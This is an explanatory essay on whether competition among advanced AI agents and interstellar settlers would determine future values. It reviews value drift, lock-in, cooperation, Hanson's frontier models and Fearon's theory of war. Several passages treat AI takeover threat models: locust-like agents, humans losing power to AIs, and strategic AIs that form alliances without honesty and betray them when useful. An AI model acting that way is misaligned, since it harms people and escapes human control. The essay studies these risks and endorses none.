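If every agent could do this, competition would select for patience but not for any particular goal. A patient music lover and a patient chess lover would grow equally fast. Agents' ultimate values would no longer affect how well they compete, so competition would stop changing those values.

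However, waiting is useful only if the music-loving AI can eventually spend on concerts without putting its property at risk. If rivals keep competing forever, it can never safely stop saving, and its life looks just like that of Bostrom's workaholics. Bostrom briefly considers this case, in which eudaemonic agents survive only by suppressing their inclinations indefinitely.

Some agents also cannot copy the winning plan without giving up what they value. Carlsmith lists several examples. An agent that refuses to lie cannot copy a plan that depends on fraud. One that wants to protect biological humans has to defend their fragile bodies, while its rivals may have nothing so fragile to defend. Some agents would not tolerate a plan that involves a great deal of suffering, though their rivals might. An agent that stops to think about whether its plan is right could also lose to one that doesn't.

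Carlsmith's most extreme example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose physics allows it to reach the next galaxy slightly sooner by burning a whole one. An AI that wanted galaxies for music, or even for paperclips, would prefer to keep the galaxy. Two such AIs could agree not to burn anything, because the race harms both. But a locust-like agent loses nothing it cares about by burning galaxies, so it has no reason to agree. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least to keep such agents from growing powerful. He also finds this alarming, because anyone able to enforce those limits could abuse that power.

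He admits that he picked the locust because of its advantage. Strategy-stealing would have to be extraordinarily robust to hold against every imaginable goal, and real competition may never produce a locust. Bad agents can also have handicaps. A commenter on the talk guessed that there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent.

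### The cost of keeping the same values

The music lover also has to make sure that whatever it becomes over 1,000 years still loves music, and agents with almost any other goal face the same problem. It will learn, redesign itself and build successors, and each change could alter its goals. Checking for this takes time and money, and some powerful designs may be impossible to check. An agent that is happy for its successors to flourish, whatever they want, can skip the checks. Carlsmith lists this as one way strategy-stealing could fail.

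Suppose two lineages start at the same size. The careless one grows at 10 percent a year, but each year 5 percent of the members that still share the founder's goals drift to new ones. The careful one prevents drift with checks that slow its growth to 9 percent. With continuous compounding, the careful lineage is 37 percent the size of the careless one after a century. But only 0.7 percent of the careless lineage still has its founder's goals, so the careful lineage has about 55 times as many members that do. After 1,000 years, the careful lineage is 1/22,000 the size of the careless one.

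The careful founder made the right choice by its own standard, because its checks gave it far more faithful successors than it would otherwise have had. But nearly all resources end up with agents whose goals neither founder chose. Those agents also have a variety of goals, so selection has more differences to act on.

A lineage whose members lose even the desire to grow will fall behind, so selection would not favour complete carelessness. Lineages with some intermediate level of care probably grow fastest. The best level may be lower where there is unclaimed territory or a promising new kind of mind, because moving quickly gains an agent much more there than in a settled region with few new designs.

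How much the careful lineage loses depends largely on how long agents keep redesigning themselves. Once it has checked a design, it can copy that design a trillion times, so the checking needed per successor becomes tiny. If good designs stopped changing after a century, the careful lineage would remain at 37 percent of its rival's size. But if agents kept finding better designs for a million years, each one would need new checks, and the careful lineage would keep falling further behind. Strategy-stealing therefore looks much more plausible for agents that have nearly finished inventing new kinds of mind than for agents still inventing them.

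### Could agents lock in their values?

If some agents could fix their values permanently, competition might shape the future only for a while. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that this will be feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They think AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

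Storing the values is the easy part. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping before the next check. With a majority vote among three copies, the chance of getting the wrong bit is about 3 in a million. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100 million. These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy. A fire could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also keep copies in many distant places. It could store entire minds the same way and consult them about situations its founders never imagined.

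But even a perfectly stored mind can change as it learns. An AI whose goal is to protect people has to decide whether an upload is a person, and its answer may change much of what it does. Finnveden and colleagues suggest regularly resetting AIs to an earlier state. For hard decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss it. The copies could also vote. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10 percent chance of drifting, a majority would drift only about once in 3,400 votes. But an argument that persuades one copy might persuade them all, and then voting would offer no protection. Finnveden and colleagues accept that a very cautious institution might have to avoid certain ideas, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology.

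All these precautions would slow down an institution that had rivals. Finnveden and colleagues mostly avoid this difficulty by considering an institution that already dominates the world, with the support of most economic and military powers. It can stop anyone from building a competitor, so its AIs do not have to be as efficient as less careful ones. This is a good reason to think values could last once competition has ended, but it does not show whether careful agents would win while competition continues.

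They also suggest that values might stabilise without much effort if technology stopped changing, humans became immortal, and developers could easily and reliably give AIs any goal. AIs would also have to be equally good at gaining resources whatever their goals. This last condition is close to the strategy-stealing assumption, so it is not independent evidence that selection would stop.

Lasting political control has been rare. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the Second World War. A dominant AI institution would have no foreign enemies and no human officials who might rebel. Its leaders would not die of old age either, though this may matter less than expected. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if they did not age.

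The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, arguing that events with extremely lasting effects, including the creation of AGI-enforced institutions, are fairly likely within our lifetimes. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers a future in which people could edit their own beliefs and preferences, so that a religious zealot could choose never to doubt again. This would make some individuals' values very stable, but it would not stop people with other values from growing faster.

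The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith is less sure, because life may be so rare that no aliens are within reach. Even so, values that lasted a billion years would affect an enormous number of lives. Competition could also return much sooner among the parts of the dominant power.

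### How competition can produce cooperation

In *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, Millidge questions whether harsh competition would destroy everything except the drive to grow. Ocean plankton compete fiercely for light and nutrients in water that is much the same over vast areas. If competition always left a single winner, one species of plankton should have replaced all the others, but thousands exist.

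His main explanation is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. Suppose plankton A grows 2 percentage points a day faster than plankton B when A is rare. As A becomes more common, a virus that infects only A also spreads, so every 10-point rise in A's share of the population cuts its advantage by a quarter of a point. At 80 percent, A has no advantage left. If its share rises to 90 percent, A grows more slowly than B and its share falls back. Both types survive, whereas a constant advantage would have taken A's share ever closer to 100 percent.

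Millidge compares this to coalitions that form against a leader. He also argues that limited energy prevents any organism from being best at everything, and that each new species creates opportunities for others.

Plankton may also be diverse because conditions in the water change before any one species can eliminate the rest, as the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson suggested in *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961). Advanced agents might control their surroundings well enough to prevent such changes. Diversity also doesn't guarantee anything valuable, since Bostrom's economy of unconscious modules could contain millions of different kinds of module.

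Millidge therefore relies more on the origins of human values. Affection, curiosity and anger at cheats evolved under intense competition. A group whose members help each other can defeat individuals who fight alone, and anger discourages cheats from exploiting the group. Millidge thinks AI societies might develop similar values because they would face similar problems. He also doubts that less competition would produce better values, because creatures under little competitive pressure tend to drift at random.

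He lists conditions under which cooperative values tend to evolve. Advanced agents could fail to meet each of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How advanced agents might fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Others can band together against a bully | One agent becomes stronger than all the rest combined |
| Gains from cooperation | Both sides benefit from trade | Agents with single, opposed goals find little to trade |
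| A need to deter cheating | Many human values exist to discourage it | Agents read each other's minds, so cheating becomes impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Agents merge or replace themselves, so nobody knows whom to blame |
| Good communication | Agents can make and adjust agreements | Messages between distant stars take years |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on general rules, such as not stealing | Agents calculate in every case whether cheating pays |

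Memory matters because it makes cheating less rewarding. Suppose two AIs score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single meeting, each AI scores more by cheating, whatever the other does. But suppose each AI will never again cooperate with a partner that cheats. Cheating then gains 2 points immediately and loses 2 in every later meeting, so it no longer gives an advantage on average once the chance of meeting again after each round is at least 50 percent. AIs that lived for a very long time could often expect to meet again, and with perfect records they would know who had cheated. Millidge thinks they might cooperate much better than humans do, partly because they could also exchange thoughts directly.

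Yet the same abilities could make cooperative values unnecessary. Most people who believe stealing is wrong do not reconsider whenever a shop is unattended, but an AI with enough computing power could. It might cooperate for millions of years without having anything we would recognise as honesty. Millidge acknowledges this possibility, although he thinks AIs may lack the resources for so much calculation.

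A commenter on the talk argues that this does not take superintelligence, since ordinary people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful. A strategic AI could explore without being curious and form alliances without feeling friendship. It would betray its allies as soon as that benefited it. The commenter also points out that an AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself, so it may have less need for allies.

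Of the conditions for cooperation, the need for roughly equal power is the most worrying for humans. Weaker agents can restrain a leader by joining forces, but if humans became far weaker than AIs, no coalition would need their help. Millidge accepts that cooperation among AIs might not include humans. Another commenter compares this with how humans have treated other species. People have learned to cooperate in groups of millions, but they have rarely extended the same terms to animals that cannot bargain or fight back.

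## Would a race to settle space use up what it wins?

Competition between advanced agents would be hardest to end in space. A government on Earth can respond to a broken treaty within days. If a colony 1,000 light-years away broke one, nobody at home would see it for 1,000 years, and a fleet sent to punish the colony would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. The stars beyond the last colony also have no owner, so whoever reaches them first may be able to keep what they find.

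### Hanson's model of the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled how settlers would behave under these conditions. He wanted to know whether alien colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy without leaving obvious traces, but the model applies equally to the descendants of humans or of their AIs.

In the model, useful resources lie at "oases", such as stars, with almost nothing in between. A craft called a seed lands at an oasis and builds a colony, which grows and then launches seeds of its own. The first seed to land gets the oasis. Each seed has to commit to one target and is too weak to try another if a different seed got there first. Nothing travels faster than light, and technology has stopped improving. Colonies make their own decisions, and their goals vary enough for selection to act on them.

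A colony that waits longer can build more seeds, but it gives rivals time to get ahead. Seeds that fly farther are more likely to hit something or break down. If a colony can build *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the flight, it founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average.

Suppose each colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so each colony founds two more on average. A colony could launch slightly earlier with fewer seeds, or aim slightly farther, and still found more than one. Its descendants would pull ahead and become the new front, until others overtook them in the same way. The front stops speeding up only when each colony founds one new colony on average. By then, any settlers who preferred to stop and do other things have fallen behind.

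As an invented example of how long settlers at the front would stay in one place, suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, and half of the surviving seeds fail in every 10 light-years. A colony with 16 seeds can then hop 40 light-years, because one seed in 16 survives that far.

| Stay at each oasis | Seeds launched | Length of hop | Stay plus flight | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 16 | 40 light-years | 100 years | 40% of light speed |
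| 30 years | 1,024 | 100 light-years | 230 years | 43% of light speed |
| 60 years | 4,096 | 120 light-years | 300 years | 40% of light speed |

Settlers who stay for 30 years win, because leaving after 20 means missing a decade of very fast growth and staying for 60 means waiting through three decades of slow growth. This fits Hanson's general result that, if the danger is the same in every light-year, colonies at the front launch only after local growth has begun to slow. They then send almost all their seeds at about the same time.

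In this model, if one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, a sturdier seed that faces half the danger per light-year has a one-in-a-million chance. A colony would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each sturdier seed.

Hanson compares the settlement front to a wildfire that turns kindling to ash but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever settlers can quickly turn into seeds. Catching all of a star's light, or mining the star itself, may take too long to be worth starting. Hanson expects large amounts of unused resources behind the front, although the paper's title suggests that a race would consume most of what it reached. He doesn't estimate the share burned, and his model is compatible with settlers burning nearly everything or less than a millionth.

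### Behind the front

Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes how such settlers might live a million years from now and explains when a central authority would lose control of them. While the home system is still growing or inventing quickly, it can send richer and more advanced ships to overrun anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows, later ships are no better than earlier ones, so rebels with enough of a lead can't be caught. An authority that wants to prevent a race therefore has to act before that point.

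Most settlers at the front eventually fall behind through bad luck. Others have already taken the best oases, so latecomers must accept poorer ones and risk finding them occupied. Hanson expects them to gamble, giving up a moderate speed for a chance at a much higher one. They launch more seeds over shorter distances and put more effort into working out which oases are free. On average, they still fall further behind. If all of them cared only about catching up, they would leave little except wrecks and abandoned colonies.

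However, a colony can leave a tiny part of its capital with settlers who give up the race, without slowing its seeds much. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. The settlers who stay can therefore keep their oasis and later fill deserted ones nearby. Selection at the front acts only weakly on what these settlers want, so their values could be almost anything. Most settled space will eventually lie far behind the front, so the race might determine the values of only a thin shell of settlers around it.

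Hanson gives at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. One of those assumptions is that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in a single voyage, so settlers must make many stops. Sandberg (2018) notes in *Space races* that selection then acts over many more generations than it would with long voyages. A type of settler that founds 1 percent more colonies per hop than another gains a 21,000-fold advantage over 1,000 hops, but only a 2 percent advantage over two.

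### Racing first and spending later

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, applied the patient music lover's strategy to space. He argued that a civilisation that wants to fill star systems with happy lives could expand almost exactly as fast as a neighbouring civilisation of "Locusts".

The patient civilisation's probes would have to carry their goals, but any probe needs an enormous store of technical and astronomical information anyway. Shulman guessed that instructions for what to do afterwards might enlarge this store by one part in a billion. Because the store is only a small part of the probe, the extra instructions might slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, it would be a hundredth of a light-year, or less than four days, behind. Stray meteorites and the uneven spacing of stars would make far more difference.

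In endless space, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Locusts would be a trillion light-years ahead and could surround their rivals. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too quickly for any ship to catch them. By Sandberg's figures, even a ship at light speed could reach only galaxies now within about 15 billion light-years. Shulman added that error-checked copying should keep the probes' goals from mutating as genes do.

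Hanson agreed in a comment that civilisations controlling much of the early frontier could end up with much of what survived the race. They would have to race as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis for their own purposes only once it was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

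This is a good answer to the worry that Locusts would inherit everything, but it does less to show that the race would use few resources. The patient civilisation burns resources as readily as the Locusts until the race ends. Shulman replied that extra speed gains less as the free oases run out. Whoever takes the last one has no reason to burn it, because there is nowhere left to go. In an evenly filled sphere, seven-eighths of the oases are more than halfway out from the centre, so most settlers would live where the race was nearing its end.

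### What extra speed buys

How much settlers would burn before then depends on physics. Wei Dai, an independent researcher, and Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, disagreed about the amount in an online exchange, *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*. Dai argued that agents could win a larger share of space by burning more resources, so each would burn too much. Greenblatt thought this possible but unlikely. He wrote that a very small fraction of the available resources could send "an absurd number of probes" at close to top speed, so burning more would not win more space, but said he had not looked into the question seriously.

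Dai responded with a language model's argument that the energy needed to outrun a rival grows without limit near the speed of light. Another participant objected that the argument needed numbers. A ship of mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and *γ* = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). The table applies this formula to a journey of a billion light-years, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

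| Speed | Kinetic energy, as a multiple of *mc*² | Arrival after a light signal sent at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9*c* | 1.3 | 111 million years |
| 0.99*c* | 6.1 | 10.1 million years |
| 0.999*c* | 21.4 | 1.0 million years |
| 0.9999*c* | 69.7 | 0.1 million years |

Over a distance of a billion light-years, going from 0.99 to 0.999 of light speed takes about 3.5 times as much kinetic energy and saves about 9 million years. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 multiplies the energy by another 3.3 and saves only 0.9 million years.

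The actual energy needed is probably higher because a ship also has to stop. Even with a perfect engine that turns all its fuel into light, a ship's total mass at launch must be 14 times that of its payload to brake from 0.99*c*, and 45 times to brake from 0.999*c*. Raising the speed from 0.99*c* to 0.999*c* therefore increases the launch energy per kilogram of payload about 11-fold, compared with 3.5-fold for a ship that doesn't brake.

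These figures support both sides of the argument. Each extra nine saves less time, as Greenblatt's supporters would expect. But if the first ship to arrive gets the whole site, a one-day lead wins as much as a million-year lead, so smaller time savings alone would not stop rivals from using more resources to go faster.

Gas and dust between the stars might limit how fast probes can travel. Sandberg calculates that the thin gas would heat a metre-wide cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 percent of light speed (*γ* = 12.2). A long, narrow probe could go faster. Dust is more dangerous to small probes than to large ones. By his formula, a grain weighing 2.5 millionths of a gram could destroy a 30-gram probe travelling at 13 percent of light speed, while a one-tonne probe could survive the same grain at well over 99.9 percent.

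Below those limits, Sandberg finds that the richer of two groups wins every site if each can see what the other is doing, because it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. A poorer group can do better by launching secretly or by gathering resources on the way. In his example, the richer group flies 200 light-years in about 240 years, and the poorer one would need about 360. If the poorer group first harvests nearby space and then sends everything it has collected, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to harvest for more than 7 years but less than 40, and its rival has to neglect to do the same.

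Even so, Sandberg concludes that travelling faster would use up very little of what settlers can reach. Raising *γ* from 2 to 100 million takes about 100 million times as much energy, but the volume of a region grows with the cube of its radius, so settlers need to harvest a region only 464 times as wide. The solar system's resources are more than enough for the slower launch.

In one year, the Sun radiates enough energy to accelerate about six trillion one-tonne probes to 0.999*c*, ignoring losses. That is dozens of probes for every star in our galaxy, and that energy is less than a ten-trillionth of the energy contained in the Sun's mass. Greenblatt is almost certainly right on the narrow point that agents don't need to burn most of their resources to send fast probes.

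### More ships, and fights over sites

Dai replied that agents could spend their resources on more ships, including warships, when extra speed stopped being useful. Sandberg's analysis is consistent with this. He writes that once rivals have reached the highest speed a probe can survive, extra probes become "lottery tickets", and agents could in principle spend any amount on them. If luck alone decides which probe lands first, a side with 60 percent of the probes has a 60 percent chance of winning.

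This rule also applies in the two-galaxy contest that Dai proposed in this exchange. It implies that building each probe with fewer resources would not reduce the waste, because each side would send more probes. Even an "absurd number of probes" might be fewer than a rival would send.

A race to settle space may end before settlers can release most of the energy in the stars they reach. They could probably start collecting a star's light quickly. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* allows 20 to 60 years for surrounding the Sun with collectors, partly based on a 2013 model that gave about 36. But stars release their energy slowly. In a million years, the Sun radiates only about one 15-millionth of the energy in its mass.

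Waiting for more light also cancels out some or all of the time that extra speed would save. Agents who can already launch at 0.999*c* would reach a target a billion light-years away a million years after light does. Even travelling at the speed of light would save them only those million years, so they would never wait longer than that to build a faster ship.

Agents could burn far more if they could turn matter into energy directly. Dai suggests using small black holes, which should give off their mass as radiation, though nobody has made one. If this works quickly, settlers could convert much of a star into ships before all the sites were taken. He also suspects that ships may be unable to travel much more than ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies. Colonies in the middle of the expansion would then keep finding new targets within range, and each could burn matter in the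 same way to reach them. Forethought is unsure whether settlers could harvest most of a star's energy fast enough to use it in a race. Another participant in Dai's exchange once thought that uncoordinated settlement would probably waste most of the galaxy's resources, but now puts the chance at about 30 percent.

War could also destroy resources. Hanson and Sandberg both assume that nobody can profitably capture a settled site. Sandberg's reason is that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving an invader worse off. That threat would not deter an enemy that only wanted to deprive its rivals. It also gives little protection to a new colony that has not yet built defences, so the fiercest fights might be over newly settled sites.

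Agents could also use the threat of destruction to get a larger share. Dai gives an example in which only one of two players can win. The cautious player values its own win at 3, its rival's win at 2 and a loss for both at 0. The reckless player values its own win at 3 and everything else at 0. Each gets a turn to press a button that gives it a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance of making both lose. If neither presses it, each has an even chance of winning.

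The cautious player goes first. If it passes, the reckless player will press the button, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. That leaves the cautious player with an average payoff of 1.2. Pressing the button first would give it 1.8, but surrendering gives it 2, so it surrenders. Neither player destroys anything, but the reckless player wins the whole prize. Greenblatt expects negotiations over space to be fairly easy because few agents are likely to have locust-like values. Dai's game shows that even an easy negotiation can go badly for the side that cares more about avoiding a disaster.

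Sandberg thinks a free-for-all would be risky even though he estimates that speed itself would use up few resources. Agents might get up to 10³⁰ times as much value from the same resources by saving them for the far future, when a colder universe will allow much more computation per unit of energy. Settlers who feared losing their resources to a rival might use them immediately instead, and nobody could stop them from far away. He warns that settlers who lose contact before agreeing on good rules could waste an enormous amount.

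## Could separate agents stop competing without a single ruler?

Settlers who want rules in place before they lose contact may not need a ruler to impose them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future, and only one is a world government.

### Futures that nobody chose

Assadi's main example of an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared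 Diamond called the switch to farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody made the choice.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi admits that no early farmers left memoirs explaining what they would have preferred, so the example is a plausible but uncertain reading of the evidence.

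The definition excludes some kinds of competition, such as firms competing in a market that a government set up on purpose, or rivals settling on a compromise that none of them finds ideal. It depends on the views of those who held power before the competition began. The workers in Bostrom's all-work scenario might love their lives, but their approval wouldn't count because it would come after the competition had begun.

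### Three conditions and a lower bound

A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants to go. Separate powers could do the same by agreement, which Assadi calls strong multilateral coordination. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, its probability is at least

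P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

With invented values of 60, 70 and 50 percent, the lower bound is 21 percent. Assadi lowers the result to allow for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. If that chance is 20 percent, the bound falls to about 17 percent.

He argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility has to be very confident about something. For example, if the three factors are equal, the probability falls below 1 percent only if each condition is more than 78 percent likely to hold when the earlier ones fail. He does not argue for particular numbers.

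The later probabilities are conditional, which affects the result. Suppose technology is equally likely to favour defence or attack. If it favours defence, there is a 90 percent chance of no world government and a 10 percent chance of no strong defensive advantage. If it favours attack, those chances are 30 and 90 percent. The overall chance of having neither is 18 percent, not the 30 percent found by multiplying the averages of 60 and 50 percent, because the technology that prevents conquest also protects those who might have been conquered.

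The premise that an evolutionary future is certain without all three conditions is open to doubt, because competition might happen to lead somewhere people would have chosen. Assadi says in the interview that he cares mainly about whether anyone can choose, not whether the result is good. If an evolutionary future means one that nobody was able to choose, the premise is almost true by definition, but the formula no longer gives a minimum chance of a bad future.

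Conditions that are too weak on their own might also be enough in combination. Suppose an agent can gain 10 units from a practice that everyone else dislikes. A treaty that fines the agent 6 units would not stop it, and neither would defences that cut its gain by 5. Together, the treaty and the defences would leave the agent with a loss of 1.

Selection could also be too slow to matter. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi suspects makes them less competitive, yet they survive. He thinks this freedom may be temporary. Technology now changes so quickly that no set of practices stays advantageous for long, but if progress slowed, selection would have time to work.

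Another apparent exception fits his scheme. Forethought's essay on lasting effects describes a country that has an AI enforce its constitution forever. But this fixes the country's long-term future only if the country comes to dominate the world or can reliably hold on to its share of power. The first is a route to world government, and the second requires either defence or an agreement with its neighbours.

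### Why rational rivals fight

War is the most obvious failure of coordination. Fighting harms both sides, so both could gain by agreeing instead on a settlement that reflects the war's likely outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what could stop two rational states from reaching such a settlement.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting costs each side 10. On average, A gets 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B gets 40 − 10 = 30, so both prefer any peaceful deal that gives A between 50 and 70. More generally, if A's chance of winning is *p* and the costs of war are *cA* and *cB*, as fractions of the prize, both sides prefer a deal to war when A's share is between *p* − *cA* and *p* + *cB*. This assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they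 can divide the prize however they like.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| War costs each side only 2 | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| B believes its own chance is 65% | 50 | 45 | None |
| Attacking first adds 15 points to a side's chance | 65 | 55 | None |
| Attacking first takes 10 points off a side's chance | 40 | 80 | 40 |

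If A thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and B thinks it has a 65 percent chance, at least one of them is wrong, but each expects more from war than the other will offer. Fully rational agents with the same information should agree on the odds, so if A and B are fully rational, one of them must know something the other does not. It may be unable to share this credibly, because a weak state would also claim to be strong, and proof might give away a secret plan.

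In 1904, for example, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. Agents that could inspect each other's workings might avoid some disagreements of this kind.

It is uncertain how often hidden information of this kind causes wars. Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an opponent refused to back down. He suggested that leaders' limited ability to analyse a complicated situation may be a more important cause of disagreement. Highly capable agents should have less trouble analysing such situations.

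Better information can make war more likely. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939, whose leaders became less willing to satisfy Hitler as they grew surer of what he wanted.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's other main explanation is that rivals may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the prize now pays 100 a year for ten years, and the winner of a war would get all the remaining income. B has a 40 percent chance of winning this year, but A is growing stronger, and from next year B's chance will be only 10 percent.

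If B fights now, it can expect 390 (40 percent of 1,000, minus 10). If it waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. From next year, A will need to offer only what B could get by fighting then, which is 80 (10 percent of 900, minus 10). Waiting is therefore worth at most 180, so B attacks. A permanent 60–40 split would be better for both, giving A 600 instead of 590 and B 400 instead of 390, but B has no reason to believe that A will keep to the split once it is stronger. As Fearon explains, the declining side goes to war to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

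Powell finds the same problem in preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over territory that would strengthen whoever gets it. In each case, power can shift so far and so fast that no believable offer makes up for it. This is worrying for AI because a laboratory whose systems improved themselves every month could overtake a country's defences before anyone had negotiated a treaty. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

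A large advantage for whoever strikes first can also mean there is no deal both sides would keep, as in the table. Fearon thinks this is rare. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until that July. He expects such advantages mostly to narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve. If attacking raises the risk of total defeat for both sides, cautious states may become less willing to fight.

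Some prizes, such as a throne, are hard to divide. Fearon accepts that this can cause war but doubts that it often does, because rivals can usually offer something else in return or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisible prizes are really another commitment problem. A lottery that gives A a 60 percent chance of the throne is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more than each expects from war. They would fight anyway only if they did not trust the loser to accept the result.

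Peace may also fail because it costs too much to maintain. Suppose power is no longer shifting, but A and B each have to spend 2 a year on weapons to deter the other. Over ten years, armed peace is worth 580 to A and 380 to B. If the winner of a war would no longer need weapons, fighting now is worth 590 to A and 390 to B, so both prefer war. Disarming would be better still for both, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

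### Making promises believable

Assadi discusses several possible solutions, including having states deposit money with a third party, which would keep the deposit of any state that broke a treaty. In the example where A is growing stronger, A could gain up to 280 by abandoning the 60–40 split after the first year, so a deposit of 300 would be enough to deter it. However, A might become strong enough to take the deposit back by force.

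Rivals might also build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement without further orders from either side. MacAskill similarly suggests in the Forethought essay that two countries could give all their military and police AIs the goal of upholding a treaty, provided each could check the other's machines.

Such checks might fail. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote inspection software for an imaginary disarmament treaty. The code had to look honest to expert readers but help one side cheat. The winning program could misidentify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a state could get credit for dismantling fakes. More capable agents would be better at both finding and hiding such tricks. Assadi therefore thinks it is too early to be very confident that AIs will coordinate almost perfectly, especially if they resemble today's neural networks,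 whose workings may be nearly as opaque to the AIs as our brains are to us.

A treaty bot with broad enough powers would itself be a singleton. Agents might also stop competing by merging into one, which would leave no partner to betray.

### Coalitions against a leader

Coalitions can restrain a leader because, as Millidge points out, an agent can be more powerful than any other agent without being more powerful than all of them combined. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of all power and six rivals have 10 percent each. The leader can defeat any three rivals together, but five together have more power than it does.

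The coalition needs only five of the six rivals, so each may hope to stay out and let the others fight. If two stay out, the remaining four can only match the leader. The leader can also try to recruit some of the rivals. If all six defeated it and shared its power equally, each would gain less than 7 points. The leader could instead offer two of them 10 points each to help conquer the other four, and keep the remaining 20.

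That would leave the leader with 60 points and the two allies with 20 each. It looks like a better deal for the allies, but the leader could then conquer them as well. They should refuse unless the leader can make a promise that will still bind it after the victory. The technology that helps rivals keep the peace could therefore also help a leader break up the coalition against it.

European states once dealt with shifts in power partly through "compensation". According to Fearon, they expected a state that gained territory to let others make gains too, so the others had less reason to attack it before it grew stronger. Agents could compensate one another in a similar way with computing hardware or energy, as long as they could measure what each had gained.

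### Living behind strong defences

An agent that nobody can conquer depends less on coalitions or promises. Assadi's historical example is the people of the Andaman Islands. Farmers took over the good land on the main continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands, so hunter-gatherers there could keep their way of life without competing. Their protection lasted only until ships improved, so a defensive advantage has to hold up against future inventions.

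Space might offer a more lasting end to competition. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. Before then, according to Forethought, if star systems are easy enough to defend, their original division would very strongly influence the final one, even if some owners traded theirs or gave them away. Strong defences would also protect a tyrant who started with 90 percent of the stars.

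Strong defences do not stop agents from racing for unclaimed stars, so agents would still have to agree in advance how to divide or share them.

### The fishers of Alanya

Small groups of people often manage shared resources without a ruler. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied many such groups in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Assadi takes one example from Ostrom's work on Alanya, a Turkish town where fishers competed for the best spots. In the 1970s, they limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered locations, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. The fishers drew lots for their starting places and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones.

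The fishers enforced these rules themselves. Anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was, who had a strong reason to object. But the fishers still depended partly on the state, because national law gave fishing cooperatives authority over local arrangements.

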